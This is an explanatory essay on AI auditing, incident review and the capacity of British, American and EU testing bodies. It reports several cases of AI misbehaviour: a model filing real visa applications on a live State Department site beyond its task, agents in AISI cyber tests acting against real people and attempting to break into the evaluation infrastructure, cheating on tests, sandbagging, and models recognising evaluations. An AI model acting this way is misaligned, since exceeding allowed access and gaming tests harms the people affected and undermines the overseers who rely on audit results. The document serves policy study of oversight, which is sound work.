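# Can governments audit AI systems, and should industry practitioners lead incident review?

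## What is an AI audit, and how does it differ from an incident review?

An AI audit is a structured assessment of whether an AI system, or the organisation behind it, meets stated criteria. An incident review is an inquiry, held after a failure, into what happened, why, and what should change. Aviation and other industries have done both for decades. Both are newer for machine-learning systems, which are software whose behaviour comes from patterns in data rather than rules written by a programmer. People disagree about who should audit these systems and review their failures.

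That disagreement involves three claims. The first is that governments lack the technical competence to audit machine-learning systems. The second is that the people who build and run such systems should therefore lead the review when one fails. The third is that unaudited compliance pushes responsibility down onto individual staff. Compliance is unaudited when companies satisfy rules with documents and signatures that no outsider compares with how the system behaves.

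Explaining why a model failed requires knowing how engineers trained it, on what data, and what the surrounding software did with its output. Officials who cannot judge a system before release will hardly be able to explain its failure afterwards, whereas the engineers who built it can. But government incompetence justifies industry leadership of incident review only if two further premises hold. The first is that nobody outside the industry has the relevant skill, including university groups, independent laboratories and specialists on government contracts. The second is that engineers will explain a failure candidly when their own employer caused it. The organisers of the AI Incident Database, a public catalogue of AI failures, agree that companies are in many ways best placed to record incidents, since they have the engineers and know the operational context. Eight years into the project,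 though, companies are still not sharing incidents as the organisers had hoped.

It is also possible to accept the premise and reject the conclusion. Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues (2026), in *Frontier AI Auditing*, argue that most governments struggle to build and keep the necessary expertise at scale, and yet what they recommend is independent private auditors working under public rules. They do not want to rely on companies "grading their own homework". (Several of them work for organisations that evaluate models, METR and Apollo Research among them, so they have an interest in that answer.)

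The claim about staff does not depend on the other two. A regulator could employ excellent engineers without ever sending them to inspect anything or changing how exposed a company's compliance officer is.

### What auditors examine

Brundage and colleagues distinguish several terms that people often confuse. Evaluation measures some property of a model or an organisation. Verification confirms a particular claim, such as a company's figure for how much computing power it used in training. An audit may include both, but its purpose is assurance. A qualified party examines records, technology and claims so that others can rely on the information, or on the statement that the company meets a standard. Under these definitions, a test score alone is not an audit, because someone must first have decided what score would be good enough.

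*Auditing large language models* (2023) separates three things an auditor can examine: the governance of the company that develops the model, the model itself, and the application that uses it. *A Blueprint for Auditing Generative AI* (2024) uses the same division. Suppose, for example, that a software firm sells a tool that ranks job applicants, built on another company's language model. A retailer buys it, and over the next year the tool rejects many qualified people, most of whom have gaps in their employment history.

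Before any of that happens, governance auditors would visit the software firm and check who approves an update, who can halt one, and how a customer's complaint reaches an engineer. Model auditors would feed the language model pairs of CVs that differ only in an employment gap and compare the scores. Application auditors would visit the retailer and check how high the managers set the cut-off, whether anybody reads the rejected applications, and whether the arrangement complies with employment law. Ideally each group passes its results to the others. If the model auditors report that the model handles employment gaps poorly, the application auditors can check whether the retailer has allowed for this, and the governance auditors can check that the software firm has a way to receive feedback.

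According to *Auditing large language models*, model audits are highly technical, while governance audits require an understanding of how companies run and an ability to talk to the people in them. *Who Should Run Advanced AI Evaluations* (2024) also describes governance audits as mostly qualitative work on documents. This difference in skills matters for the claim about government competence, which treats auditing as a single skill. A public audit office that could not test a language model might still be able to find out that nobody at the software firm had the authority to stop an update.

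*Can AI be Auditable?* (2025) places the European Union's AI Act on the governance side, because the Act requires companies to have data-management practices, technical documentation and archived system logs. Brundage and colleagues found that, as of December 2025, third-party assessments concentrated on models and paid comparatively little attention to how companies manage risk. Either emphasis could miss the retailer's problem. The software firm's paperwork may be in order while the tool discards good applicants, and a model that passes every laboratory test can still cause harm if the cut-off is badly chosen. An audit conclusion can also become misleading within days or weeks, because companies keep changing the systems.

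### Who audits whom

*Outsider Oversight* (2022) calls a company's check of its own products a first-party audit. In a second-party audit, a contractual partner, or someone that partner hires, typically checks whether the supplier has kept to the contract. The retailer might do this before paying for the hiring tool. Ostensibly independent parties carry out third-party audits, usually to standards fixed in advance.

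When the audited company pays a consultant to do the audit, some people would call the consultant a third party, and others would deny that the audit is external at all. *From Transparency to Accountability and Back* (2024) uses "external" for auditors the organisation hires and "third-party" for those it does not, including regulators, journalists and non-profit groups. The simplest course is to use "third-party" for any auditor, including a government agency, that belongs to neither the audited company nor its customers, and to ask separately who pays.

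The point matters in practice. Mascellino (2026), in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*, reported in September that six AI companies had signed a voluntary accord on internal controls, audits and board oversight. Desai (2026), in *Schellman CEO*, objects that the accord calls for independent assessments without specifying who is qualified to make them or what independence requires. For example, a firm might help design a developer's safety controls and then charge for assessing them. Desai's company sells such assessments and could profit from stricter entry requirements for assessors, but that does not make the scenario less plausible.

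### Reviewing a failure

Suppose the rejected applicants complain to the retailer. An auditor checks the system against set criteria, whereas an incident reviewer starts from particular rejections and works backwards, asking which version of the model scored these people and whether anyone had changed the cut-off. The reviewer might find that the retailer stopped reading rejected applications in February to save time, that an update in March changed how the model treated employment gaps, and that nobody answered a recruiter's email about odd results. An audit the previous autumn could at most have warned that something like this might happen. The auditors may also have used the wrong criteria. If these covered only sex and ethnicity, the tool could have correctly passed the audit, and the reviewer would conclude that the criteria need changing.

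Sidhu, Scholefield and colleagues (2026), in *Open Problems in AI Incident Governance*, say the main goal of incident analysis is to prevent future incidents. They say it needs technical records, which are logs of how people used the system, what it did, and changes to its instructions or permissions. It also needs organisational records, such as later design changes, documented safeguards, and the procedure for raising concerns with senior staff. Ezell, Roberts-Gaal and Chan (2025), in *Incident Analysis for AI Agents*, apply the method to agents, meaning AI systems that carry out tasks by operating other software. They trace failures to system factors such as training data, contextual factors such as the tools available to an agent, and cognitive errors such as misreading a request. They note that outsiders cannot do this analysis when developers keep incident reports internal.

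A government that is bad at auditing is not necessarily as bad at incident review. Reviewers have a narrower task than auditors because they already know what failed, but they depend more on records that only the company holds. Both differences are missing from the argument that industry should lead reviews because governments cannot audit.

Reviewers can also examine near misses, which are events that caused no harm but could foreseeably have done so, as when the recruiter spots the odd rankings before any rejection letters go out. *The Incident Report Is Becoming a Building Block of AI Governance* (Hoefer, 2026) describes what appears to be a real near miss. In October 2026, the AI company Anthropic disclosed that a model under test had been unable to load a practice copy of a US government form, so it found the real form on a live State Department website and submitted it. The model filed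 20 incomplete visa applications in May and August. The department processed none of them and said that its systems were never compromised.

Definitions differ on whether such an event counts as an incident. Wei and Heim (2025), in *Designing Incident Reporting Systems for Harms from General-Purpose AI*, include events that could have caused harm. Sidhu and colleagues note that the EU AI Act's "serious incident" category mostly covers harm that has already occurred. They add that mature high-risk industries collect near misses systematically, and that AI has no widely adopted equivalent.

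### Finding causes and assigning blame

After a serious failure, people usually want both an explanation and someone to hold responsible. An inquiry into causes looks for whatever would have prevented the failure. A court, or a regulator with the power to fine, has to prove who broke which rule.

Witnesses have reason to stay silent when the same officials look for causes and punish wrongdoing. Say an engineer at the software firm saw the strange scores in April and let the update stand. That admission would be the best lead for people looking for causes, but an enforcement office would treat it as a confession. If the same officials do both jobs, any competent lawyer will tell the engineer to keep quiet. If the officials promise leniency to keep the engineer talking, they give up evidence they would need to punish anyone. This argument from incentives explains why one body seldom does both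 jobs well, but it doesn't prove that none could.

In American road safety, two agencies investigate crashes, but only one of them enforces the rules. *An Argument for Hybrid AI Incident Reporting* (Dixon and Frase, 2024) describes the National Transportation Safety Board, which investigates significant accidents to find their root causes but cannot compel anyone to follow its recommendations. It is a public investigation board, a government body that has legal powers to investigate accidents and is usually separate from the regulator that punishes. The National Highway Traffic Safety Administration enforces the rules and also investigates crashes, including 42 between 2016 and 2021 that likely involved driver-assistance systems. In 2021 it ordered manufacturers and operators to report such crashes, and it recorded 522 between that July and May 2023. The first figure counts investigations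 and the second counts reports, but they suggest that companies report many more crashes when the law requires it. Dixon and Frase recommend mandatory reporting for AI as well, and an independent agency to investigate significant incidents.

A safe harbour is a legal promise not to use a candid report against whoever made it, or to do so only in limited ways. It is meant to encourage candour without ruling out all punishment. GovAI's *Improving Frontier AI Incident Reporting Regimes*, a policy brief of September 2026, recommends that governments pilot such arrangements to encourage early reporting. Brundage and colleagues use the term slightly differently, for protecting outsiders who research or audit AI systems in good faith, and they are wary of creating a gap in liability. The hiring tool raises the same concern, because the rejected applicants may find it harder to win compensation if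 the engineer's admission can't be used in court.

In a practitioner-led review, people working in the industry set the scope, do the analysis and write the findings. The purpose is to find causes, and the engineers who write the report cannot fine anyone. Even if industry should lead every review, the state would still be responsible for punishment and would need officials who can understand the evidence.

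### What regulatory capacity consists of

Besides technical knowledge, those officials need regulatory capacity, which is the staff, money, computing power, access, legal powers and independence that a public body requires to do its job. A body can have plenty of one of these and very little of another.

Most of the worry about competence concerns staff. *Position* (Reuel, Soder and colleagues, 2024) cites American figures from 2017 in which fewer than 1% of new AI PhDs went into government and over 65% into the private sector. Those figures are old, but the paper's aviation example is less dated. The Federal Aviation Administration had engineers and legal power over the certification of the Boeing 737 MAX. But the engineers did not fully grasp the risks of the flight-control software later implicated in the crashes, so it received a low-risk classification and escaped closer scrutiny. A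 larger budget would help with recruitment, since public salaries are well below those in industry, but expertise would still take time to build. Agencies also need to pay for computing power, because permission to test a large model is of little use without the machines to run it many times.

Britain's AI Security Institute and the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation, government bodies that test advanced models, have roughly the opposite problem to the aviation regulator's. They evidently have the skill, since Brundage and colleagues credit them with finding safety issues that developers fixed before release, but developers take part voluntarily. Evaluators in general depend on company goodwill for access, which can range from sending a model questions to inspecting its internal workings. Legal powers also vary in extent. The transport board, for example, can investigate but cannot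 compel changes.

The remaining issue is independence. Gadinis (2026), in *Trump just explained why an AI agency cannot work. He is right*, points out that since the Supreme Court's decision in *Trump v. Slaughter* in June 2026, every federal agency except the Federal Reserve answers to the White House. Even if a new AI regulator had superb engineers and full access, the president could dismiss its head at will. Gadinis, a law professor at Berkeley, would rather have outside auditors check the companies against an independently written standard. His argument against government auditing does not depend on the government lacking technical skill. Moving the work out of government does not solve the separate problem of independence from industry. Reuel and colleagues observe that standard-setting organisations rely predominantly on contributions from the industry they are supposed to constrain.

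The claim that governments lack technical competence is therefore mostly about staff. If they instead lack access or legal power, hiring better engineers will not help much, but a legislature could provide what is missing.

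## What must a government be able to do to audit a machine-learning system?

If governments are mainly short of staff, it matters what those staff would have to do. Auditing a model involves several different jobs, and only some of them require a machine-learning engineer. Suppose a government wants to know whether the language model in the hiring tool treats people with employment gaps fairly.

### The steps of a model audit

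Auditors have to start with criteria they can test. "Treats people fairly" is too vague, so somebody must turn it into a specific rule. For example, when two CVs differ only in a one-year gap, the model may push the one with the gap below the retailer's cut-off in at most 1 case in 1,000. An engineer can advise on whether that is measurable, but choosing 1 in 1,000 over 1 in 100 is a judgement about how much unfairness to tolerate. Officials already make similar judgements about drinking water and children's toys. For more dangerous abilities, such as helping somebody make a weapon, auditors also need a chemist or virologist who knows what real help would look like.

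The auditors then obtain access to the model and design tests to suit that access. For the hiring tool, they might write several hundred realistic CVs for different occupations, with gaps of various lengths. Casper, Kolt and colleagues (2024) warn in *Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits* that the choice of inputs can bias the result. A system may pass simple statistical tests for discrimination while its underlying reasoning remains biased, and a developer who knows the test questions can adjust the model's answers to those questions alone. So the auditors should keep their CVs secret and, above all, out of developers' training data.

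Testing for dangerous abilities requires an extra step called elicitation, which means drawing out the most that the model can do. A model that fails a task at first may succeed with better instructions, more attempts, extra software tools or a little further training. Auditors want to know what a determined user could get the model to do, so a test without thorough elicitation makes the model look safer than it is. A model may also underperform deliberately, which researchers call sandbagging. In December 2025 Britain's AI Security Institute (AISI) published an evaluation of ten methods for detecting sandbagging.

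Running the tests takes engineers, secure computers and people to monitor them. AISI's *Building a more secure environment for evaluating dangerous capabilities* (2026) describes what followed a cyber test in which the institute gave AI agents internet access to mirror the tools an attacker would have. In a few runs, the agents went beyond their task and took sustained action against real people. AISI paused its highest-risk cyber tests. Before resuming them, it tightened the internet controls, added real-time monitoring and reconsidered how it designs the tests. A government that wants to test such systems therefore needs expertise in computer security as well as machine learning.

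Auditors also need to interpret scores. In another cyber test, AISI accidentally set an impossible task, and the model wrote and ran code on an outside service to try to get into the institute's evaluation infrastructure. An auditor who looked only at the score would have recorded a failure and missed both the broken task and the attempted break-in. Cheating can also produce a pass that does not reflect the ability being tested. AISI uses an automated monitor to look for cheating and treats its counts as lower bounds because the monitor may miss some cases.

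Beyond the model itself, the auditors check whether the company's filters work, whether anyone reviews complaints, and whether the company ran the tests it had promised on the version it now sells. Finally, they write a report. Casper and colleagues argue that readers cannot properly interpret an audit unless they know what access the auditors had and which methods they used, so a result of "passed" is of little use on its own. Some findings should stay confidential, though, because a detailed account of how to defeat a safeguard would help the people the safeguard is meant to stop.

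### What each level of access reveals

Auditors with black-box access can only send the system inputs and see its outputs. They can, for example, feed it pairs of CVs and count the failures, but they cannot tell whether a good result comes from the model or from a filter added afterwards. Asking the model for its reasons doesn't settle this because, as Casper and colleagues point out, language models' justifications tend not to match how they reached the answer.

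White-box access lets auditors inspect the model's parameters (the numbers it learned in training) and its internal activity, and train it further. They can calculate how a small change to an input would alter the output, and a program can use that information to search for inputs that make the model fail. Such searches often find strings that look like gibberish, which no human tester would think of typing. Auditors can also retrain the model on a few harmful examples to see whether an ability the developer had suppressed comes back, which matters if customers can retrain the model or if someone might steal it. Grey-box access falls between black-box and white-box access and takes several forms. For example, auditors might see the probabilities that the model assigned to each possible next word.

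In principle, white-box access also helps with the harder problem of showing that a failure will *not* occur. Casper and colleagues give the example of a model that might pander to a user's politics. Auditors with black-box access can only collect conversations in which it doesn't. Auditors with white-box access would have much stronger evidence if they found that no classifier could tell from the model's internal activity whether the user was conservative or liberal. This method would help little with the hiring tool. The model has to read the employment gap on the CV, so its internal activity will almost certainly register the gap whether or not the model penalises it. Casper and colleagues also concede that thorough analysis of this kind is difficult to scale to large models.

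"Outside-the-box" access means access to everything around the model: documents, code, training data, internal test results, and technical help from the developer's staff. Auditors need this to find out why something went wrong. For instance, researchers who inspected widely used training datasets directly found hateful and child-abuse material that others had overlooked. Internal test results show what the developer knew and when, and they save auditors from repeating work. But documents record what people did or intended, so an auditor with all the documents and no access to the model still would not know how it behaves today.

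*From Transparency to Accountability and Back* treats black-box access as the necessary minimum and lists its advantages: auditors can easily repeat queries, the same method works on any model, and the developer runs less risk of a leak. Google went further in 2021 while lobbying on the EU's AI Act, claiming that there would always be better ways to verify a system's performance than direct access to source code, such as auditing inputs and outputs. Casper and colleagues call this claim unsubstantiated. Google was partly right about source code, which contains little of what a model has learned, but that is a reason to let auditors see the parameters as well.

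Leaks are a more serious objection, since a stolen model could be very valuable and might be dangerous. Casper and colleagues suggest that developers either let auditors run white-box analyses remotely, without giving them the parameters, or host them in a secure room on the developer's premises. They compare the on-site option to the work of the International Atomic Energy Agency, whose more than 300 inspectors from about 80 countries visit nuclear facilities. A government could therefore audit a model without holding a copy. It would probably need a law to do so, because developers have strong incentives to limit what outsiders see.

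### How many clean tests are enough?

Suppose auditors run *n* independent tests and the model passes all of them. If its true failure rate is *p*, the chance of this result is (1 − *p*)^*n*. The 95% upper bound on the failure rate is the value of *p* that makes this chance 5%. If the true rate were any higher, the auditors would have had a more than 95% chance of seeing at least one failure.

The bound is the value of *p* for which (1 − *p*)^*n* = 0.05. Taking natural logarithms of both sides gives *n* × ln(1 − *p*) ≈ −3. When *p* is small, ln(1 − *p*) is very close to −*p*, so *p* ≈ 3/*n*, which statisticians call the rule of three.

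To rule out a failure rate above 1 in 1,000, our imaginary government's auditors need 2,995 trials without a failure. If they stop after 100, they have ruled out only rates above about 3%. A model with a failure rate of 1 in 1,000 would pass 100 trials in a row about 90% of the time, and 1,000 in a row about 37% of the time. If one failure occurs, the auditors need roughly 4,700 trials in total to support the same bound.

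A computer can score 3,000 pairs of CVs in an afternoon, but testing for rare and serious failures is much harder. To rule out a failure rate above 1 in a million, auditors would need 3 million trials without a failure. If each trial consists of an agent working for an hour, the trials would take about 340 years of running time. Auditors could finish sooner by running thousands of copies at once, but someone would still have to pay for the computing time.

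Any statistics office can do the arithmetic, but its assumptions are harder to meet. If the auditors wrote 30 CVs and ran each one 100 times, they have 3,000 results but may have learned about only 30 situations. If the outcome depends entirely on the CV, the bound is close to 10%, about a hundred times weaker than 3,000 independent results would give. The bound also applies only to the kind of case that the auditors sampled. Three thousand clean results on English CVs from office workers are weak evidence about warehouse staff whose CVs were translated from Polish, and an update to the model may make all the results out of date. More generally, Casper and colleagues state that without additional assumptions, no finite number of queries can guarantee anything about a black-box system.

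People who want to misuse a model break the sampling assumption in a different way, by searching for a prompt that works, which they can then share. A model that gives dangerous help in response to only one prompt in a million could pass 3,000 random tests almost every time and still be unsafe once somebody finds that prompt. To account for misuse, auditors have to look for the worst case instead of measuring the average failure rate, and they need people who are good at attacking models to do it.

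### When the model suspects a test

The bound also fails if the model behaves differently because it suspects a test. Researchers call the ability to recognise a test "evaluation awareness". AISI's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2 December 2026) reports that several properties that make AI systems possible to monitor are weakening. According to 凤凰网's *AI学会"心算"还能躲监控？* (2026), a Chinese news report on those findings, Anthropic's model Claude Mythos 5.2 considered whether it was being evaluated in 96% of the runs in one pre-deployment test.

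At that rate, in 2,880 of 3,000 clean trials (96%), the model would have considered that it might be in a test. If it always behaves well when the thought comes up, the auditors can learn how it behaves the rest of the time only from the other 120 trials, and the bound rises from 0.1% to about 2.5%. This is a pessimistic reading. The figure comes from one test of one model, and a model can consider that it might be in a test without believing it, let alone acting on it. But a model might also recognise a test without writing anything that shows it, in which case even the 120 trials are doubtful.

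Evaluators have already struggled to tell whether models would behave the same way outside a test. When AISI tested two earlier Anthropic models, Mythos Preview and Opus 4.7, neither spontaneously tried to sabotage safety research. AISI called this encouraging but said it could not rule out that the models behaved differently because they were aware of the evaluation. In January 2026, Apollo Research found no egregious misalignment in preliminary testing of Claude Opus 4.6. But Apollo did not expect to learn much without substantial further experiments, because the model so often said that it might be in a test. *Igor Ivanov's Shortform* quotes this passage from Anthropic's published account of the model.

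It is now hard to claim, at least for the most capable models, that the results of black-box audits are "guaranteed to be faithful" to how a system would behave in practice, as *From Transparency to Accountability and Back* did in 2024. Apollo Research (2026) still considers black-box tests valuable for a preliminary assessment, but warns that models' awareness of being evaluated increasingly affects tests for deception and similar behaviour. This is much less of a worry for the hiring tool, because treating a test CV differently would bring the model little benefit, though it might benefit the developer a great deal.

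Two partial remedies are to make tests more realistic, which requires scarce expertise, and to look inside the model, which requires even more. Another source of evidence is the logs of what the system did in ordinary use, when nobody was testing it. AISI's *Will it become harder to oversee AI systems?*, which introduces a report based on 25 expert interviews, includes monitoring during use and investigation after incidents as parts of oversight, alongside audits before deployment. A government with few specialists may find it easiest to start with the logs, provided that the company keeps them and has to hand them over.

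### How other industries divide the work

A government does not have to do all of this itself. *Public vs Private Bodies: Who Should Run Advanced AI Evaluations and Audits?* (Stein, Gandhi and colleagues, 2024) examines how nine existing regimes split auditing between public and private bodies. Eight are American: civil aircraft certification, medical software approval, radio device authorisation, audits of public companies' annual reports, monitoring of securities ratings, and cybersecurity checks on nuclear plants, on the power grid and on defence contractors. The ninth is the EU's regime for large online platforms.

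For each regime, they asked who develops the audit, who collects the evidence and who judges it. They then scored the industries as low, medium or high on seven factors. Four of these make up what they call criticality: the harm that outsiders might suffer, how uncertain the risks are, how costly it is to verify a company's claims, and how sensitive the information is. Public bodies were more involved where criticality was high and a few firms dominated the market, as in nuclear cybersecurity and aviation. Private auditors did most of the auditing where the potential harm was lower and there were a large number of things to check, as with radio devices.

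From this Stein and colleagues derive a three-step logic:

1. Ask how critical the audit is. If the risks are severe or poorly understood, or if the auditors must see sensitive information, the auditor should be independent, meaning a public body or somebody whom a public body appoints.
2. Ask who has the staff, skills and access to do the work efficiently, or could build them up. A large volume of routine audits favours private firms.
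3. Choose the type of auditor whose characteristics fit the answers.

Applied to AI, this leads them to recommend that public bodies take a direct part in grey-box and white-box tests for critical risks, such as threats to national security. Private auditors under public oversight could handle governance audits, most security audits and standard black-box benchmarks. (Whether private auditors stay honest when the audited company pays them is a separate problem.)

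They also estimate how many people a public body would need. For each American regime with usable data, they divided the number of staff who do audit work by the industry's revenue, then scaled the result to the American AI industry, estimated at $25 billion in 2024. Aviation, for example, has about 1,800 such staff for a $63 billion industry, or 29 per billion dollars, which gives roughly 720 for AI.

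| Regime | Public audit staff | Scaled to a $25 billion industry | Technical share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nuclear plant cybersecurity | 40 | 1,250–2,000 | 40–60% |
| Aviation | 1,800 | 600–900 | 70–90% |
| Medical devices | 1,200 | 100–200 | 70–90% |
| Power grid cybersecurity | under 30 | 250–400 | 70–90% |
| Securities ratings | 30 | under 30 | 0–20% |
| Radio devices | under 30 | under 30 | 20–40% |
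| Company accounts | under 30 | under 30 | 70–90% |

Stein and colleagues conclude that if AI remains high in criticality and market concentration, a jurisdiction the size of the United States would need hundreds of public auditors. They call the figures rough approximations, and some are very rough. The nuclear estimate comes from dividing 36 people by a market that the appendix puts at $0.36 billion. Those numbers give a scaled figure of 2,500, which is above the published range, and a small error in the size of the market would shift it by hundreds of people. Where an agency's budget listed several duties, Stein and colleagues often assumed that its staff spent equal time on each. The need for auditors also may not grow with revenue, since a company that doubles its sales of the same model has not doubled the number of models to audit.

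A bigger problem is that the comparison shows how regimes divide the work but doesn't measure whether they do it well. Stein and colleagues acknowledge this and assume, following a theory of hybrid organisations, that a regime works when its auditors suit the conditions of the industry. Aviation has one of the most heavily public regimes of the nine, yet its regulator misjudged the Boeing 737 MAX. Nine cases are also too few to separate the effect of criticality from the effects of politics and historical accident. Some of the measurements are odd, too. They measured public concern by counting Google News results, and got 43 million for cybersecurity at nuclear plants and 50,000 for the power grid. I doubt that people are several hundred times more worried about nuclear plants.

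Most importantly, the comparison doesn't establish where AI belongs on the scale. The average of the seven factors runs from 1 to 3, with nuclear cybersecurity at 2.66 and securities ratings at 1.5. Stein and colleagues put advanced AI anywhere between 1.7 and 2.86, depending on how dangerous it turns out to be and which audit is being considered. Someone who thinks the risks are modest could accept all three steps of the argument and conclude that private firms should do nearly everything.

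### Which jobs need machine-learning specialists?

Stein and colleagues also asked 11 people with experience of AI audits how many staff each task would take for a single model. Three worked at AI companies, three for regulators, three at non-profits and two at universities. Looking one to three years ahead, and assuming that the risks are high, they estimated that each of four tasks would occupy between 10 and 100 people for a month: expert attacks on the model, drawing out dangerous behaviour, studying how people interact with the model, and studying its wider effects on society. Together these tasks come to between 40 and 400 person-months per model. With so few respondents and a tenfold range, the estimates are too uncertain to plan staffing around, but they are far higher than those for paperwork. Documenting a company's quality management would take one to three people two to eight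 weeks, and documenting its risk management would take one or two people one to four weeks.

Different kinds of audit also need different skills. Stein and colleagues would use compliance auditors for governance audits, security professionals for security audits, and social scientists for studying effects on society. They would use machine-learning engineers for benchmarks, and would add specialists in subjects such as biology for attacks on the model. So the expertise that people worry government lacks matters mainly for designing difficult tests, drawing out a model's abilities, doing white-box analysis and interpreting strange results. The low share of new AI PhDs entering government, which Reuel and colleagues cite, is an obstacle to those tasks but not to reading a company's records.

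Much of what ordinary inspectors could do is routine record-checking. If the software firm has promised to test every major update for bias, an inspector can ask for the release log and the test reports and compare them. If the log shows a major update in March and there is no test report for it, the inspector has found a breach without knowing anything about neural networks. The inspector can also check whether the version number on a report matches the version the retailer is using, whether a manager signed off the release before or after the results came in, how long the firm keeps its logs, and what happened to the recruiter's email about odd rankings.

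The inspector can't judge whether a test was any good. A report on 30 CVs, each run 100 times, would look just like a report on 3,000 different CVs to somebody who did not know to ask how many were distinct. A government therefore needs at least a few people who can read a test report critically and tell the inspectors what to ask. It does not have to employ all of them. Stein and colleagues suggest keeping a pool of accredited experts from universities and private firms, and using mixed teams of officials, appointed specialists and senior people from the AI company itself. The company's people would have to explain the system, not grade it.

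## How capable are the government bodies that test frontier AI models?

Britain, the United States and the European Union each have a public body that tests or regulates frontier models, the most capable AI models of their day. Britain's AI Security Institute (AISI) is a research directorate of the science ministry. The American body, part of the Commerce Department, began as the US AI Safety Institute, became the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), and is now the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI). The EU AI Office, part of the European Commission, enforces the AI Act's rules on general-purpose models, which can do many kinds of tasks and are used by other companies to build products.

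The testing bodies have very different weaknesses. AISI has skilled testers but no legal power over the companies. The AI Office has extensive legal powers but only a small testing unit. CAISSI has little money and no permanent director, and it has stopped publishing the reports that would let outsiders judge its skill.

### Britain's hardest cyber test

In December 2026 AISI published results from Zero Energy, a simulated company network of the kind testers call a cyber range. A cyber range lets testers watch an AI agent attempt a break-in without putting real computers at risk. AISI knew about this danger from the earlier test in which its agents acted against real people.

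The AI Security Institute's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) reports that a model first completed one of the institute's ranges, which are simulated company networks, in April, but that range imitated a small and weakly defended firm. The Zero Energy range has stronger defences. Constantin's *GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours* (2026) reports that, unlike earlier ranges, it had no weak path for models to find. The institute spent five months designing, building and securing it with the security firm SpecterOps, and the National Cyber Security Centre, the government's cyber-defence agency, reviewed the design.

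AISI then ran three OpenAI models on it:

| Model | Runs solved | Median time | Median cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol | None | – | – |
| GPT-6 Astra | All 11 that finished | 42.6 hours | $429 |
| GPT-6.2 Astra | All 12 | 15.4 hours | $168 |

The costs are estimates of model usage. GPT-6.2 Astra's quickest run took 5 hours 18 minutes and cost about $50.

Showing that a model *can* do something takes far fewer runs than the thousands auditors need to rule out a rare failure. If the runs are independent, 12 successes out of 12 put the success rate above about 78% with 95% confidence, because 0.78^12 is roughly 0.05. The figure for GPT-6 Astra is a little weaker because it leaves out any runs that did not finish, and those may have been going badly. All the runs took place on one network, Zero Energy, so the bound does not apply to company networks in general.

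The test conditions favoured the models, which ran with their cyber safeguards off. AISI's technical report, *Cyber Testing of GPT-6.2 Astra and GPT-6 Astra* (2026), warns that the results do not reflect performance with those safeguards on, as in the public version. Thesis9's *Can GPT-6.2 Astra Hack a Network on Its Own?* (2026) adds that no security team was watching the network and that a setup error gave the model a head start.

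Testing without safeguards makes sense if the aim is to learn what a model can do, because users sometimes find ways around safeguards. The setup error is harder to excuse, because it leaves some doubt about how often the models would have succeeded from the intended starting point. Reviewing a design does not guarantee that engineers build it correctly. AISI has made other mistakes, such as accidentally setting an impossible task in an earlier cyber test, though to its credit it disclosed them.

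Even so, Zero Energy makes it hard to argue that governments cannot test advanced AI. The result was also useful in practice. *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (Zorz, 2026) reports that the NCSC urged organisations to revisit their risk assessments.

Some of the skill, however, came from a private firm, so this is evidence of what a government can organise, not only of what its employees can do alone. Zero Energy is also an evaluation, not an audit, in the terms Brundage and colleagues use. AISI did compare the result with OpenAI's own "Critical" threshold for cyber capability and agreed that both newer models meet it, but OpenAI had already given GPT-6.2 Astra that rating at launch. Nobody has yet seen how AISI would fare in a public disagreement with a developer about a dangerous model.

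Keeping tests hard enough for new models is also difficult. The models solved the range the first time AISI used it, and the institute's chief executive, Henry de Zoete, wrote that it had expected the range "to hold for a lot longer". If the best model always solves a range, testers can only use it to check whether the next model is faster or cheaper. AISI therefore has to start building a harder one.

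### Staff, pay and movement between laboratories and government

In *Britain's AI Assurance Approach Needs a Second Act*, Cavanaugh and Camilleri (2026) wrote in November that AISI had brought top technical talent into government despite paying less than the private sector, and that its pre-release tests had found dozens of vulnerabilities.

This weakens the pessimistic argument based on the tiny share of new AI PhDs who enter government, because a testing body doesn't need a large share. Even the hundreds of public auditors that Stein and colleagues had in mind might well take such jobs for reasons other than money. AISI can also offer them the chance to test an unreleased model with its safeguards off, which few employers outside the laboratories can do.

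Low pay still causes problems. Staff who leave for a laboratory take their experience with them, and an evaluator who hopes to work at a company may hesitate to embarrass it. People also move in the other direction. Jade Leung worked at OpenAI before joining AISI, and the Cabinet Office's *Dr Jade Leung appointed Vice-Chair of the AI Security Institute* (2026) announced in September that she would also advise the government's AI Taskforce on security. Somebody who has worked inside a laboratory knows which records exist and which questions are awkward, but may also have friends there or own shares in it. Governments can require officials to sell their shares and to wait before joining a company they have tested, but strict rules make the job less attractive to the few people who can do it.

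The AI Office's staffing problem is more obvious. *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team* (Stan, 2026) reported on 28 July that the Office's evaluation unit had 36 staff. Stein and colleagues' interviewees estimated that the four most demanding testing tasks take 40 to 400 person-months per model. If all 36 staff did nothing else, they would have 432 person-months a year, enough for between one and about ten models. The interview estimates were rough, and outside experts could add capacity. But some of the unit's staff may not be engineers, and they also have to read company documents. The Office has since appointed a lead scientific adviser to support testing, according to *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information* (Mätzler).

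CAISI has had trouble keeping a director. The administration hired one in April and fired him within days, according to *Staff at the US center for AI safety* (Associated Press, 8 November 2026, published by ABC News). His replacement, Chris Fall, resigned in July after three months (Stanciuc, 2026, *Head of America's AI safety agency resigns after three months*). Since then the head of CAISI's parent institute has also served as CAISI's acting director, and other staff have left. A bigger salary budget might have kept some of the engineers, but it would not have prevented the firing of the director hired in April.

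### Money and computing power

CAISSI receives $10 million a year, which the Associated Press put at about one-eighth of the annual budget of its British counterpart, AISI. That implies AISI receives roughly $80 million. If a specialist costs CAISSI $300,000 a year in salary, benefits and overheads, its whole budget would pay for 33 of them and leave almost nothing for computers, secure premises or outside experts.

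The gap looks likely to widen. In October 2026 the British government announced an additional £120 million ($161 million) for AISI, according to Hürriyet Daily News' *UK pledges more funding to guard against AI risks*. That is about twice AISI's implied annual budget and 16 times CAISSI's. The yearly increase will be smaller if the government spreads the money over several years.

*Prepared, Not Paralyzed*, a November 2025 report by Egan, Michaels and Withers for the Center for a New American Security (CNAS), a think tank, describes AI as vital to national security but mostly built and understood by private companies. It recommends that the US government make CAISI its lead agency on AI risks and fund it accordingly. It argues that the private sector lacks both the national-security expertise and the commercial incentive to manage those risks itself. A year later, CAISI has a new name and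 a budget an eighth the size of AISI's.

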